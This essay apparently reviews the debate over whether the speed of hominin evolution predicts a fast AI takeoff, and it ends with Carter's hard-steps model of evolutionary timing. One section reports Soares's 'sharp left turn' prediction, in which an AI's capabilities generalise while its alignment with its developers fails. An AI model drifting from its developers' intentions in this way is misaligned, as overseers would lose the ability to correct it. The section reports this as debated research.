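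The premise about AI developers is the easiest to check. According to the supplement, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. By these figures, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in four years, or five quadruplings. The improvement was impressive. GPT-2's text soon became incoherent, while GPT-4 did better than 89 per cent of people on the American bar exam, according to an editor's note in the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). But the gains were spread over all five quadruplings, and after them AI was still not far above people in general. Developers can clearly add as much hardware as hominins did, but whether it has the same effect remains an open question.

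Yudkowsky also expects engineers to find each step no harder than natural selection did, because they can plan ahead. Natural selection has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless, but an engineer can imagine the whole wheel. He supposes that engineers need 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because they would already have built nearly all of the parts. He writes that human intelligence is the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have. He accepts that both steps could be so much easier for engineers that they take equally long, but sees no reason to expect it.

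In a footnote, he says that if he turned out to be wrong, he would conclude that there was some way to match the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like a real one, as had already happened with chess. This describes language models fairly well, since they have a lot of complex cognition but lack much of the basic cognition that underlies it in animals. His argument could still apply to a future AI built more like an animal.

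### Bostrom's overhangs

Bostrom's argument starts from a formula in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, weighted by quality, divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Takeoff is fast if the effort rises steeply or recalcitrance falls. He thinks recalcitrance could fall at around human level. For example, a single missing insight might have been holding everything back. Or a system's general reasoning ability might improve unnoticed while its specialised tricks still give better answers, until general reasoning overtakes them.

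He also describes "overhangs", resources that might be unused when AI reaches human level. A machine that could read as well as a ten-year-old, but far faster, might master the Library of Congress within weeks. If the software needed little computing power, its owners could quickly run many more copies. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of his chapter, asked why such a machine would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. Language models did read much of the internet in pretraining, long before they could reason well. Developers have also been buying all the computing power they can get, so most of both overhangs is gone.

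Bostrom's other reason is that an AI may eventually do most of the work of improving itself. The loss of the overhangs doesn't weaken this argument. Nor does the argument depend on any facts about hominins, so it would be just as strong if humans had taken 100 million years to evolve from apes.

### How small was the addition?

Alexander compares the 7 million years since humans split from chimpanzees with 500 million years of animal evolution. If AI's history, which began in the mid-1950s, followed the same proportions, the step from chimpanzee to human would take about one year. He calls the comparison very forced, and counting from the first primates instead would give about seven years.

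Measuring computation gives a much more dramatic answer. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. She used it as a high estimate of what it might take to train an AI that could transform the world. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at about 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

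A similar figure for hominins needs three inputs:

- **Brain power.** Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives 10^15 FLOP per second for a human brain. If hominin brains averaged half the modern size, the figure is 5 × 10^14.
- **Time.** Seven million years is 2.2 × 10^14 seconds, so one hominin alive at every moment would have performed about 10^29 FLOP.
- **Population.** If between 10,000 and 100,000 hominins were alive at a time, the total is 10^33 to 10^34 FLOP. This is the least certain input.

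The hominin share of Cotra's total computation is then between one part in a hundred million and one part in ten million. Measured by time, the share was 1.2 per cent. Taken at face value, the computation estimate implies that anyone with enough computation to repeat evolution as far as the apes would need very little more to reach humans.

But Cotra's figure includes every animal, most of them tiny creatures whose descendants never came close to being human, while the hominin figure includes a single lineage. A fairer comparison follows our own line of descent, one ancestor at a time. About 573 million years, or 1.8 × 10^16 seconds, passed between the first nerves and our split from chimpanzees. If our ancestors in that period averaged a hundredth of a modern human's brain power, they would have performed 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP. That average is generous, since for most of that time they were small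 animals with very small brains. The hominins' 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP is nearly 40 per cent of the combined total.

That method probably exaggerates the hominin share, because earlier ancestors lived in larger populations, and selection acts on populations. If those populations were a thousand times larger, the share would fall below 0.1 per cent. The share can therefore be 40 per cent or a hundred-millionth, depending almost entirely on which animals are counted, so it is poor evidence for a fast takeoff. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, adds that Cotra's total could itself be wrong by many orders of magnitude, partly because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Some of that error would cancel out in the ratio, since hominins had an environment too.

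Another participant in the reading group had suggested a similar argument without the numbers. As animals became larger, rarer and slower to breed, evolution had less computation to work with, yet intelligence seems to have risen faster. The reply was that selection for intelligence may also have changed, which can't be determined by counting operations.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* places all humans close together on the scale of intelligence, which suggests that an AI that went quickly from ape level to human level would not then take decades to pass through the human range. He writes that in everyday life people imagine a scale with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. His own scale is much longer, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and the last two almost touching. He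 argues that both men have the same brain parts, with at most some minor genetic adjustments in Einstein's. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far off to the right.

Bostrom printed a version of the picture and quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would slowly pass mice and chimpanzees, still looking stupid to everyone, and then cross the whole human range in a month or so. Bostrom thought that building a machine as intelligent as the village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human.

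The picture uses similarity between brains as a measure of engineering effort, which Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks is a mistake. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some very fast and some barely moving because their fuel tanks are broken. Someone whose home-made car is almost as fast as the slowest might expect to catch up with the fastest soon. But the slow rocket cars already contain nearly all of the fast ones' design, and the home-made car doesn't.

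In the same way, harmful mutations arise in every generation and selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence whether or not a better brain was hard to design. Grace's most extreme example is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed a dead person's level of intelligence long ago but did not then quickly surpass living people. A reader objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, the most important feature of a brain. Grace replied that this was her point, since brains with similar structures can still differ in important ways.

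AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds evidence that the human range is wide. The best researchers in a laboratory are often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, and in one Putnam mathematics competition a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Chess programs took decades to get from amateur level to world champion, though AI Impacts notes that most of the well-documented cases of such progress are board games. Differences in training also explain some of the spread in human performance.

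### Four ways to reconcile the pictures

Alexander found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he saw Grace's data. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), published on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, he looked for a way to accept both.

He began with Grace's explanation that people differ because of harmful mutations. He thought this explained why people differ, but not why the differences look large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse. Erdil's point about unequal practice in chess also applies, because mutations can explain only the differences that remain between people with equal training. Even those differences may be a bad standard for measuring AI progress. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* describes the possibility that they are caused by something other than the number of parameters and the amount of data, which are what AI developers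 increase.

Alexander next suggested that the brain is built for things other than tasks like chess. He imagines a girl whose powerful gaming computer will only run Minecraft, so she has to do her homework on a very slow calculator built from Minecraft blocks. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way. If so, the worst players are close to the worst possible, and a program has to cover nearly the whole task to get from them to the champion. This fits the wide range of human ability in chess and the narrow range in walking. Alexander doubted the idea because of self-driving cars. Driving seems to use abilities that the brain evolved for, yet in 2017 the cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. But driving also requires knowing the rules and guessing what other people will do, and some of the worst drivers are drunk or untrained, so it is not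 a very clean counterexample.

He also considered that machines might be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, with an average somewhere in between. He was puzzled that the average fell within the human range so often. A good answer from one of his readers was that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance, so there are none for tasks like compiling spreadsheets. This explanation looks better now than it did in 2017, because language models are extremely uneven in their abilities. That unevenness also makes Yudkowsky's line hard to use. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that narrow AI ends up below humans on such a line even when it beats them at its own task, because it can do so few others.

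Alexander's last suggestion was that the range of human intelligence really is immense. On an invented scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee and continued at the same pace, it would need another 45 to reach Einstein. But nobody has such a scale. Alexander tried a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human by ratio, but smaller by subtraction.

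He noticed that this suggestion supports both sides. A wide human range means AI could take a long time to cross it at a steady pace. But it also means evolution covered an enormous distance in a few million years, so intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Grace's evidence therefore weakens the picture of Einstein next to the village idiot, but if anything strengthens the premise about hominins.

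Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. Others still expect a sudden jump, but from a different kind of AI than language models. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, that the human brain proves this core exists, and that AI built on it will be far more powerful and need far less compute. Because this prediction is not about language models, their gradual progress and success are not evidence for or against it. The argument depends on how much we can infer from the human brain about a design that nobody has built.

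## The view that evolution's timing says little about AI

The hominin argument for a fast takeoff assumes that the step from ape to human is evidence about intelligence in general. Its critics think the step was sudden for reasons specific to evolution. Christiano argues that natural selection hardly favoured the ability to build technology until very late. Erdil points out that the genome is too small to hold a trained mind, which makes evolution a poor match for AI training. Pope attributes the human lead to culture, which let knowledge outlive the people who acquired it. These arguments weaken the evidence for a fast takeoff, but none shows that takeoff will be slow.

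### What natural selection favoured

In a 2018 essay, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano argued that a chimpanzee's survival has little to do with designing technology, doing science or accumulating knowledge. Natural selection therefore did little to improve these abilities in chimpanzees, and simple changes that would have improved them a great deal may have gone unused. Once selection favored these abilities, they could improve very quickly. Christiano gives two reasons why selection could fail to favor such valuable abilities. It does not favor skills for their usefulness to distant descendants, and it acts on individuals, who gain almost nothing by teaching the next generation even when the group gains enormously.

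AI developers want useful systems from the start. If an easy change would make a system much more useful, they will probably find it while the system is still weak. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily, although abilities that nobody is aiming for may still improve suddenly.

His "slow" takeoff is fast by most people's standards. He defines it as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would happen within a year of the first.

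Yudkowsky replied that the step from ape to human shows how much a small change can do, whatever natural selection was favouring. Brains selected for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other people could also design nuclear power plants. He conceded that progress might look different when developers aim at general ability, and he found it very plausible that general ability would first appear in an AI much weaker than a human. Christiano predicts something similar, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why the next steps should take years, since someone could soon give the same system a hundred times more compute.

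Christiano also argued that the human case can teach us only so much. Suppose intelligence normally improves smoothly, but there was a 50 per cent chance that natural selection would produce a jump anyway, for the reason he gives. Observing the jump can then at most double the odds that intelligence is jumpy by nature. Someone who started at 20 per cent would end up no higher than 33 per cent. If the chance was only 10 per cent, the odds could rise tenfold, and the same person could reach 71 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks the chance was low, because theories that explain away a few awkward facts are often wrong. Neither he nor Christiano had a way to measure it, so they were left with different judgements.

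They also disagreed about how one process overtakes another. Christiano said that cultural evolution must have overtaken biological evolution when the two were equally fast, and that AI will overtake human researchers in the same way. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in hominid history this had happened. Nobody can answer that, because the two speeds have no common scale.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed programming, where progress is easier to observe. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually, making programming much faster long before any takeoff. They have developed in roughly this way. But this is only mild evidence for Christiano, because Yudkowsky also expected them to keep improving, with some jumps, and asked what Christiano predicted differently.

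### Could chimpanzees have had culture?

Ngo reduced Christiano's argument to two questions: whether there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. Ngo thought Christiano needed the answer to both to be yes, and put the chance of that at 50 per cent for the first and 30 per cent for the second. If the answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is 15 per cent. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought these arguments covered a small part of what matters.

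On the first question, he considered three explanations for why chimpanzees lack advanced culture:

| Explanation | Ngo's credence that it is the most important | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Steady progress, if developers aim at usefulness |
| Culture is of little use without better general and social skills | 40% | Possible sudden gains |
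| Cultural skills are too complex without those other skills | 15% | Possible sudden gains |

Christiano's explanation, which has the highest credence, is that a single animal with a talent for language gains little, because a speaker needs a listener and the listener needs some assurance that the speaker is honest. Ngo doubted that this was a complete barrier, because other kinds of cooperation have evolved by starting among relatives.

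Culture could suddenly become useful once learners copy skills accurately enough. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it passes through about twenty, and at 99 per cent about a hundred. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable. Similarly, a small gain in reliability might allow AI to build on its own work for much longer.

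Ngo was more sceptical about the developers. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. A neglected idea may also have a larger effect if someone finds it late, when much more compute is available. Developers cannot always train for what they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that useful abilities would follow, much as human abilities followed from selection for something else.

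Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that the two questions missed the point. He said that simple changes obviously did turn an ape into a human, and that developers need not be especially good at finding such changes. Even if they were as short-sighted as natural selection, he would expect gradual progress as long as they kept judging systems by their usefulness. He compared this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly. The physicist suddenly improves at algebra, but nobody would call the delay an oversight, because the physicist's aim was to learn physics.

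Ngo then defined a simple change as one that about 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. He also suggested imagining a breeder who selects monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys' progress would be much more gradual than human progress, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be similar.

Shah is right that the target of selection matters more than the skill of whoever is selecting. But his argument works only if usefulness is the target, and in a single training run it often isn't, as GPT-3 shows. Usefulness is closer to being the target across the industry, because companies drop systems that nobody wants to use. Ngo himself mentions another reason to expect steady progress, which is that people can do the parts of a job that an AI cannot. An AI with half the necessary skills is therefore already worth something,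 whereas an animal with half the skills it needs dies. So the economic value of AI could rise steadily even if its abilities came in jumps.

### What fits in a genome

Natural selection acts on genes, and the human genome is far too small to describe a trained brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible forms, so it can hold two bits per pair, or 6 billion bits (750 megabytes) in total. Erdil, who uses this argument, gives too low a figure, 400 megabytes, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion. Storing the strength of each of the brain's 100 trillion connections in a single byte would take 100 terabytes, more than 130,000 times what the genome can hold. Even if every gene were devoted to the brain, there would be only one bit for every 17,000 connections. Most genes are obviously not devoted to the brain, and humans share a significant part of their genome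 with plants.

Learning during life therefore has to supply most of the detail. Erdil compares evolution to the work of the engineers who design a neural network and its training method, and an individual's education to the training run.

The genome cannot list skills connection by connection, but it can still give babies the kind of head start that Sutskever suspects people have in vision and movement. A short rule can produce a large and orderly structure. For example, a rule that connects neighbouring points in the retina to neighbouring points in the brain can set up a great many connections at once. Newborn foals can walk within hours, before they have had time to learn much.

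Erdil estimates that learning up to the age of 30 takes 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, while Cotra's figure for all animal evolution is 10^41. Treating evolution instead of a lifetime as the training run therefore multiplies the computation by at least 10^16. It also makes the share of evolutionary time that hominins took irrelevant to the share of a training run that complex cognition will take. Mineault and colleagues blurred the distinction between evolution and a lifetime when they called evolution a "training run".

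Human development does not fit the claim that complex cognition emerges faster than basic cognition. Most children walk at around one and talk in sentences by about three, but need another fifteen or twenty years before they can do original mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because children's brains are still growing, schools decide when to teach algebra, and genes help with walking far more than with algebra. Still, if AI training resembles a lifetime more than it resembles evolution, child development is the more relevant comparison.

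The genome argument leaves one part of the evolutionary analogy intact, which is that evolution and AI research are both searches for good designs for a learner. Modest changes to an ape's design turned out to have very large effects, and researchers might discover something similar in AI. But they have been searching for about 70 years, with methods very different from natural selection, so nobody can convert 7 million years of hominin evolution into a number of years of research.

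### The sharp left turn

A warning about AI safety also relies on the comparison with hominins. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", when some AI would eventually begin to perform well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The AI would need no specific training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He thought its alignment, or tendency to do what its developers intend, would fail at the same time. Similarly, natural selection gave people hunger and sexual desire because these led to more offspring, but people invented contraception once they understood enough.

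Soares expects AI abilities to rise sharply because many different training tasks teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately, and an AI that has learned those lessons can apply them anywhere. He says he does not mean an AI that redesigns itself. Humans cannot redesign their brains, yet they have far surpassed every other animal. He points out that the record for speed, altitude or weight carried by any animal rose sharply once humans had machines.

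Soares lists the usual objections, including that natural selection did not optimise very intelligently and that the human advantage was simply culture, but he declines to argue with them. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He does not specify the thresholds in advance, which makes his prediction hard to test.

### Learning that dies with the learner

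Pope developed the objection about culture. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small changes in the population's genes carry over. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture preserved only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. The fraction is a guess, and the calculation counts each update as equal to a whole round of selection, but either assumption could be off by a factor of a thousand without reversing culture's advantage.

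On this account, human brains improved gradually, and progress sped up suddenly because lessons began to accumulate instead of being lost when each person died. AI developers have no such waste to eliminate. They put most of their compute into one large model, which keeps what it learns in its parameters, rather than training billions of small models and deleting each one after a short life. They do start each new model from scratch, but this loses little because each uses several times more compute than the last. If every model used ten times as much compute as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used about a ninth as much as the newest.

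Pope argues that to repeat the human jump, developers would have to create a learner inside the training process, give it billions of times more compute than the process that shapes it, and leave it unsupervised. Researchers have tried milder versions of this. One, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner learning process than in its outer one. Later work got about the same performance with almost no inner learning.

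Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. He thinks human history supports no side of the debate, including his own, as *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* notes, because its causes don't apply to AI. He also allows for two routes to a fast takeoff. AIs could speed up AI research, or gather new training data for themselves much faster than human scientists can. Both resemble culture in that one generation's work helps train the next, but Pope expects smaller jumps because neither would suddenly introduce a process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before it.

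Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes the biology in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals pass things on without genes in many ways. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers influence their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same, and these neurons seem to be suited to learning by imitation. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and animals had already evolved so many ways to do it, it is strange that such a large gain was still available.

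Kulveit thinks culture may have been a new kind of evolution, in which ideas spread, compete and improve across many brains. It would have begun once each idea produced more than one copy of itself on average. The critical ingredient could then have been something small and specific, like a piece of code, rather than a greater capacity to transmit knowledge. Kulveit doesn't claim to know that this happened, but he concludes that nobody understands the human jump well enough to rule out an equivalent in AI.

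Pope answered that the channels animals use to pass on knowledge already carry as much as they can. Imitation gives each generation a head start of roughly fixed size, so knowledge does not accumulate. Human culture could carry more and more knowledge, which allowed learning during life to add to the rate of progress. This explains why imitation in monkeys did not lead to science, but not why the human channel began to grow when the others did not, which is the explanation Kulveit says is missing.

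### Does AI have a bottleneck of its own?

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes Pope's picture of AI training as a single continuous lifetime. That picture fits training but not what happens afterwards. A language model can learn a new notation or writing style from a few examples in a conversation, but it loses this when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. Kulveit made the same point about GPT-4, which does not retain what someone taught it in one chat when they open a new one.

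This looks a lot like the bottleneck that Pope thought AI didn't have. Models work through a huge number of problems every day, but by default what they work out in one conversation doesn't change their parameters. If developers suddenly found a way to keep all of it, progress could speed up sharply. The gain would probably be smaller than it was for humans, because much of what models do in conversations repeats what they already know, and pretraining has already given them most of recorded human knowledge.

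Developers are also removing the bottleneck gradually. Models can write notes to read later, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects this to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. A commenter on *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* points to a method the company Sakana published in February 2026 for turning documents directly into changes to a model's parameters. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the problem may be easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Notes and document updates are partial solutions, and if the rest of the solution also arrives in parts, a single jump is unlikely.

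Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks remembering more would still not be enough. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but says Pope explains only one of three things that progress requires, producing ideas and passing them on. The other two are selecting the good ideas and building on them without limit. Language models resemble humans in how much knowledge they can take in, but Byrnes thought the models available when he wrote had hardly any ability to select ideas in a way that accumulates.

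Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. They can do this because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, and this judgement improves with practice. AI can do something similar when a computer can check its work, as with proofs, but Byrnes, like Narayanan, points out that many fields offer no such check. Byrnes's remark that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture is out of date. But he expected external checking to work for proofs, so this progress is little evidence about whether AI can judge ideas in other fields.

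Byrnes replaces the evolutionary analogy with an imaginary designer called Ev, who made humans 100,000 years ago, with brains like ours, and then left them alone. When she comes back, they have antibiotics, video games and nuclear weapons, although their design has barely changed. This version avoids the genome argument, because the AI corresponds to the human learner and its developers to Ev. It also differs from Pope's account, in which the jump came from removing an obstacle once. Byrnes thinks Ev would be even more surprised if she returned after another 100,000 years, because people can keep discovering things indefinitely.

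Byrnes would bet that the change in AI would be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years. In the discussion of Pope's essay, one commenter argued that learning without human data is just another improvement in algorithms, with no reason to arrive more abruptly than others. As long as text is plentiful, predicting it is the more efficient way to learn. Pope added that an AI can teach itself wherever it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Since that gap varies from field to field, his point suggests that AI would go beyond human knowledge in one field after another, starting with those where answers are easy to check.

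### Learning from human writing

Language models learn almost entirely from examples of complex cognition, while evolution had none to copy. A commenter on Pope's essay calculated that reading ten trillion fragments of text at one per second would take about 317,000 years, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. The text also contains results that people took thousands of years to work out.

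Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that training on large amounts of data had offered another route to some human abilities. This training picks up patterns much faster than evolution adds genes, but he considered the patterns shallow and thought a deeper kind of general ability was still to be found. Hominin evolution provides little evidence about this route, because AI models can start by learning from text written by modern humans, which our hominin ancestors did not have.

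Learning from human text also complicates a popular explanation for the success of language models, Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, asks whether language models are an example of this, given how much human knowledge goes into them. To the extent that they succeed by copying people, their rapid approach to human level is a poor guide to how fast they would improve beyond it, where there is nobody to copy. Progress could slow there, except in fields like mathematics where AI can learn from checking its own attempts.

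Human writing could also make AI progress accelerate. Another commenter on Pope's essay suggested that AI might reach a level of understanding at which everything it has read suddenly becomes much more useful, because it can tell good reasoning from bad and combine ideas from different fields. That would be a "boost from culture" after all, and possibly a larger one than early humans received, since there is now much more culture to draw on. The suggestion rests mainly on the commenter's sense that small differences in students' ability to learn grow into large differences in what they can do as adults. It would be more convincing if someone could say what level of understanding is required, or how to recognise an AI that is close to it.

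## Does a long wait in evolution mean a hard step?

The time a step took in evolution may not show how hard it was, because there is only one history to look back on, and every step towards people succeeded in it. People on both sides of the takeoff debate still tend to assume that slow steps were hard and quick ones were easy. That would be a fair guess if the process could be observed many times.

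Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare the possibility that human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life with the possibility that it needs so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In either case, anyone intelligent enough to ask would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. It weakens a popular argument that engineers should soon be able to create intelligence because blind evolution did, since evolution may have needed an enormous number of planets to produce it once.

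How much the selection effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers, and the existence of humans is no evidence about how easily they evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is also evidence for theories on which there are many observers. Someone who began undecided between the two possibilities would then favour the easy one by about 10^1000 to one. But the same assumption makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, as long as that idea had any chance of being true beforehand, which is hard to accept. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises a different objection to the selection argument, made by Whitmire. He argues that before life appeared on Earth, it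 was more likely to appear if life starts easily, so its appearance should still count as evidence for an easy start.

### Carter's hard steps

Most work on what evolution's dates mean relies on self-sampling. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) updates a self-sampling argument that the physicist Brandon Carter first published in 1983. The argument starts from the coincidence that humans appeared when the Earth was a little under 5 billion years old, while the Sun will burn for about 10 billion years in total. These times depend on different processes, biological evolution and nuclear physics, so they could easily have differed by a factor of a million. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than it did here, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, observers exist only on the rare planets where it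 evolves unusually fast, and even there they mostly appear late. Carter preferred the second explanation.

Carter concluded that at least one step on the way to intelligence was hard, meaning that it was unlikely to happen in the time available. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on how much time there is. He gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with only a dozen.

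Suppose *n* hard steps must happen in order on a planet that stays habitable for a time *T*. Once the previous step is complete, each step has a constant chance of happening per year and would take an average time τ if the planet stayed habitable forever. The probability density for a wait of length *t* is (1/τ)e^(−*t*/τ). When τ is much longer than *T*, the exponential term stays close to 1 throughout the habitable period, so the density is about 1/τ whether the step comes early or late.

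The density for the whole sequence is the product of the separate densities, and it is the same for every set of waits that fits into *T*. Summing it over all those sets gives the probability that a planet completes the sequence, which is *T*^*n* divided by the product of *n*! and all the τs. This is tiny, but observers live only on planets that succeeded, so the density that applies to them is the original density divided by this probability. That equals *n*!/*T*^*n*, which doesn't depend on any τ.

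So on successful planets, every way of dividing *T* into *n* waits and a remainder is equally likely. The *n* + 1 pieces add up to *T* and have the same distribution, so each averages *T*/(*n* + 1), no matter how hard the steps were.

For example, life on a planet that is habitable for 5 billion years might have to complete two steps, with the odds used in *Great filter hard step math explained intuitively*. One step has a 4 per cent chance of happening within that window, so with no time limit it would take about 120 billion years on average. The other has a one-in-a-million chance and would take 5 million billion years, some 40,000 times as long. About one planet in 50 million completes both. On those planets, each step takes about 1.67 billion years on average, and about the same amount of time remains afterwards. The easier step is only about 17 million years quicker on average, a difference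 too small to detect in a single fossil record.

Easy steps, by contrast, take about their usual time. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful attempt, the times are about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. It is easy to guess that the first two times belong to the easy locks, but the other three are too similar to show that one lock is a hundred times harder than another.

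The habitable time left after the last hard step has the same average length as the wait for each step, so it gives a rough count of the steps. In 1983 Carter thought the Earth had another 5 billion years, which suggested only one or two. Later climate models cut the figure to about 1 billion because the Sun is getting brighter, and Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) discusses an estimate that life on land could last up to 1.86 billion more years, which would lower the count to two or three.

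### What a short wait can show

A long wait is evidence that a step was not very easy, but it cannot show which of two hard steps was harder. A very short wait is more informative, because a hard step rarely happens that quickly. On a planet that completes *n* hard steps within a time *T*, the probability that a particular one takes less than a time *t* is 1 − (1 − *t*/*T*)^*n*. With five hard steps and a window of 5 billion years, the probability of a wait under 6 million years is about 0.6 per cent. An easy step that takes 3 million years on average would take less than 6 million about 86 per cent of the time. Such a short wait is therefore more than a hundred times as likely for this easy step as for a hard one.

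The step from ape to human took roughly that long, but this would suggest that the step was easy only if the split from chimpanzees had completed an earlier hard step, because the wait for a hard step begins when the previous one ends. Nobody has suggested that it did. If the previous hard step was the origin of animals, about 600 million years ago, the probability of a final wait no longer than that is 47 per cent, so the wait would not be surprising.

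The dates make it unlikely that two hard steps happened after the split, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one did. That one could be language. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) mentions the possibility that human grammar needed a particular combination of mutations, each useless by itself, which could have been extremely improbable. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* considers symbolic language a possible bottleneck, along with the genetic code. Others think language evolved gradually under natural selection, as the eye did. The hominin argument for a fast takeoff assumes that there was no such lucky accident, and the dates alone can't rule one out.

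A short wait is also weaker evidence that a step was easy if disasters can undo earlier progress. A lineage then has to complete its remaining steps before the next disaster, so observers will tend to find themselves on planets where those steps happened quickly. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* describes this effect. Shulman and Bostrom think the effect is modest at plausible rates of disaster, because a longer history also gives hard steps more chances to happen.

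They also conclude from the timing that there cannot have been hundreds of hard steps if about a billion years remain. With hundreds of steps, each would have taken less than 30 million years on average, and the time left after the last one would also average less than 30 million years. Luck may explain a handful of transitions, but ordinary evolution must have been enough for everything in between.

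### Who chooses the steps?

All this depends on knowing which events were steps, and writers disagree about that. The table compares Carter's list with the four transitions that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues analysed. The last column shows the five most popular candidates from the survey in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024).

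| Candidate | Carter | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Mills and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photosynthesis that produces oxygen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Complex cells | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual reproduction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Animals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Humans or human intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these lists has a separate entry for nerves, vision or learning. The lists include basic cognition only as part of the origin of animals, so the hard-steps literature offers little support for the idea that basic cognition was the hard part.

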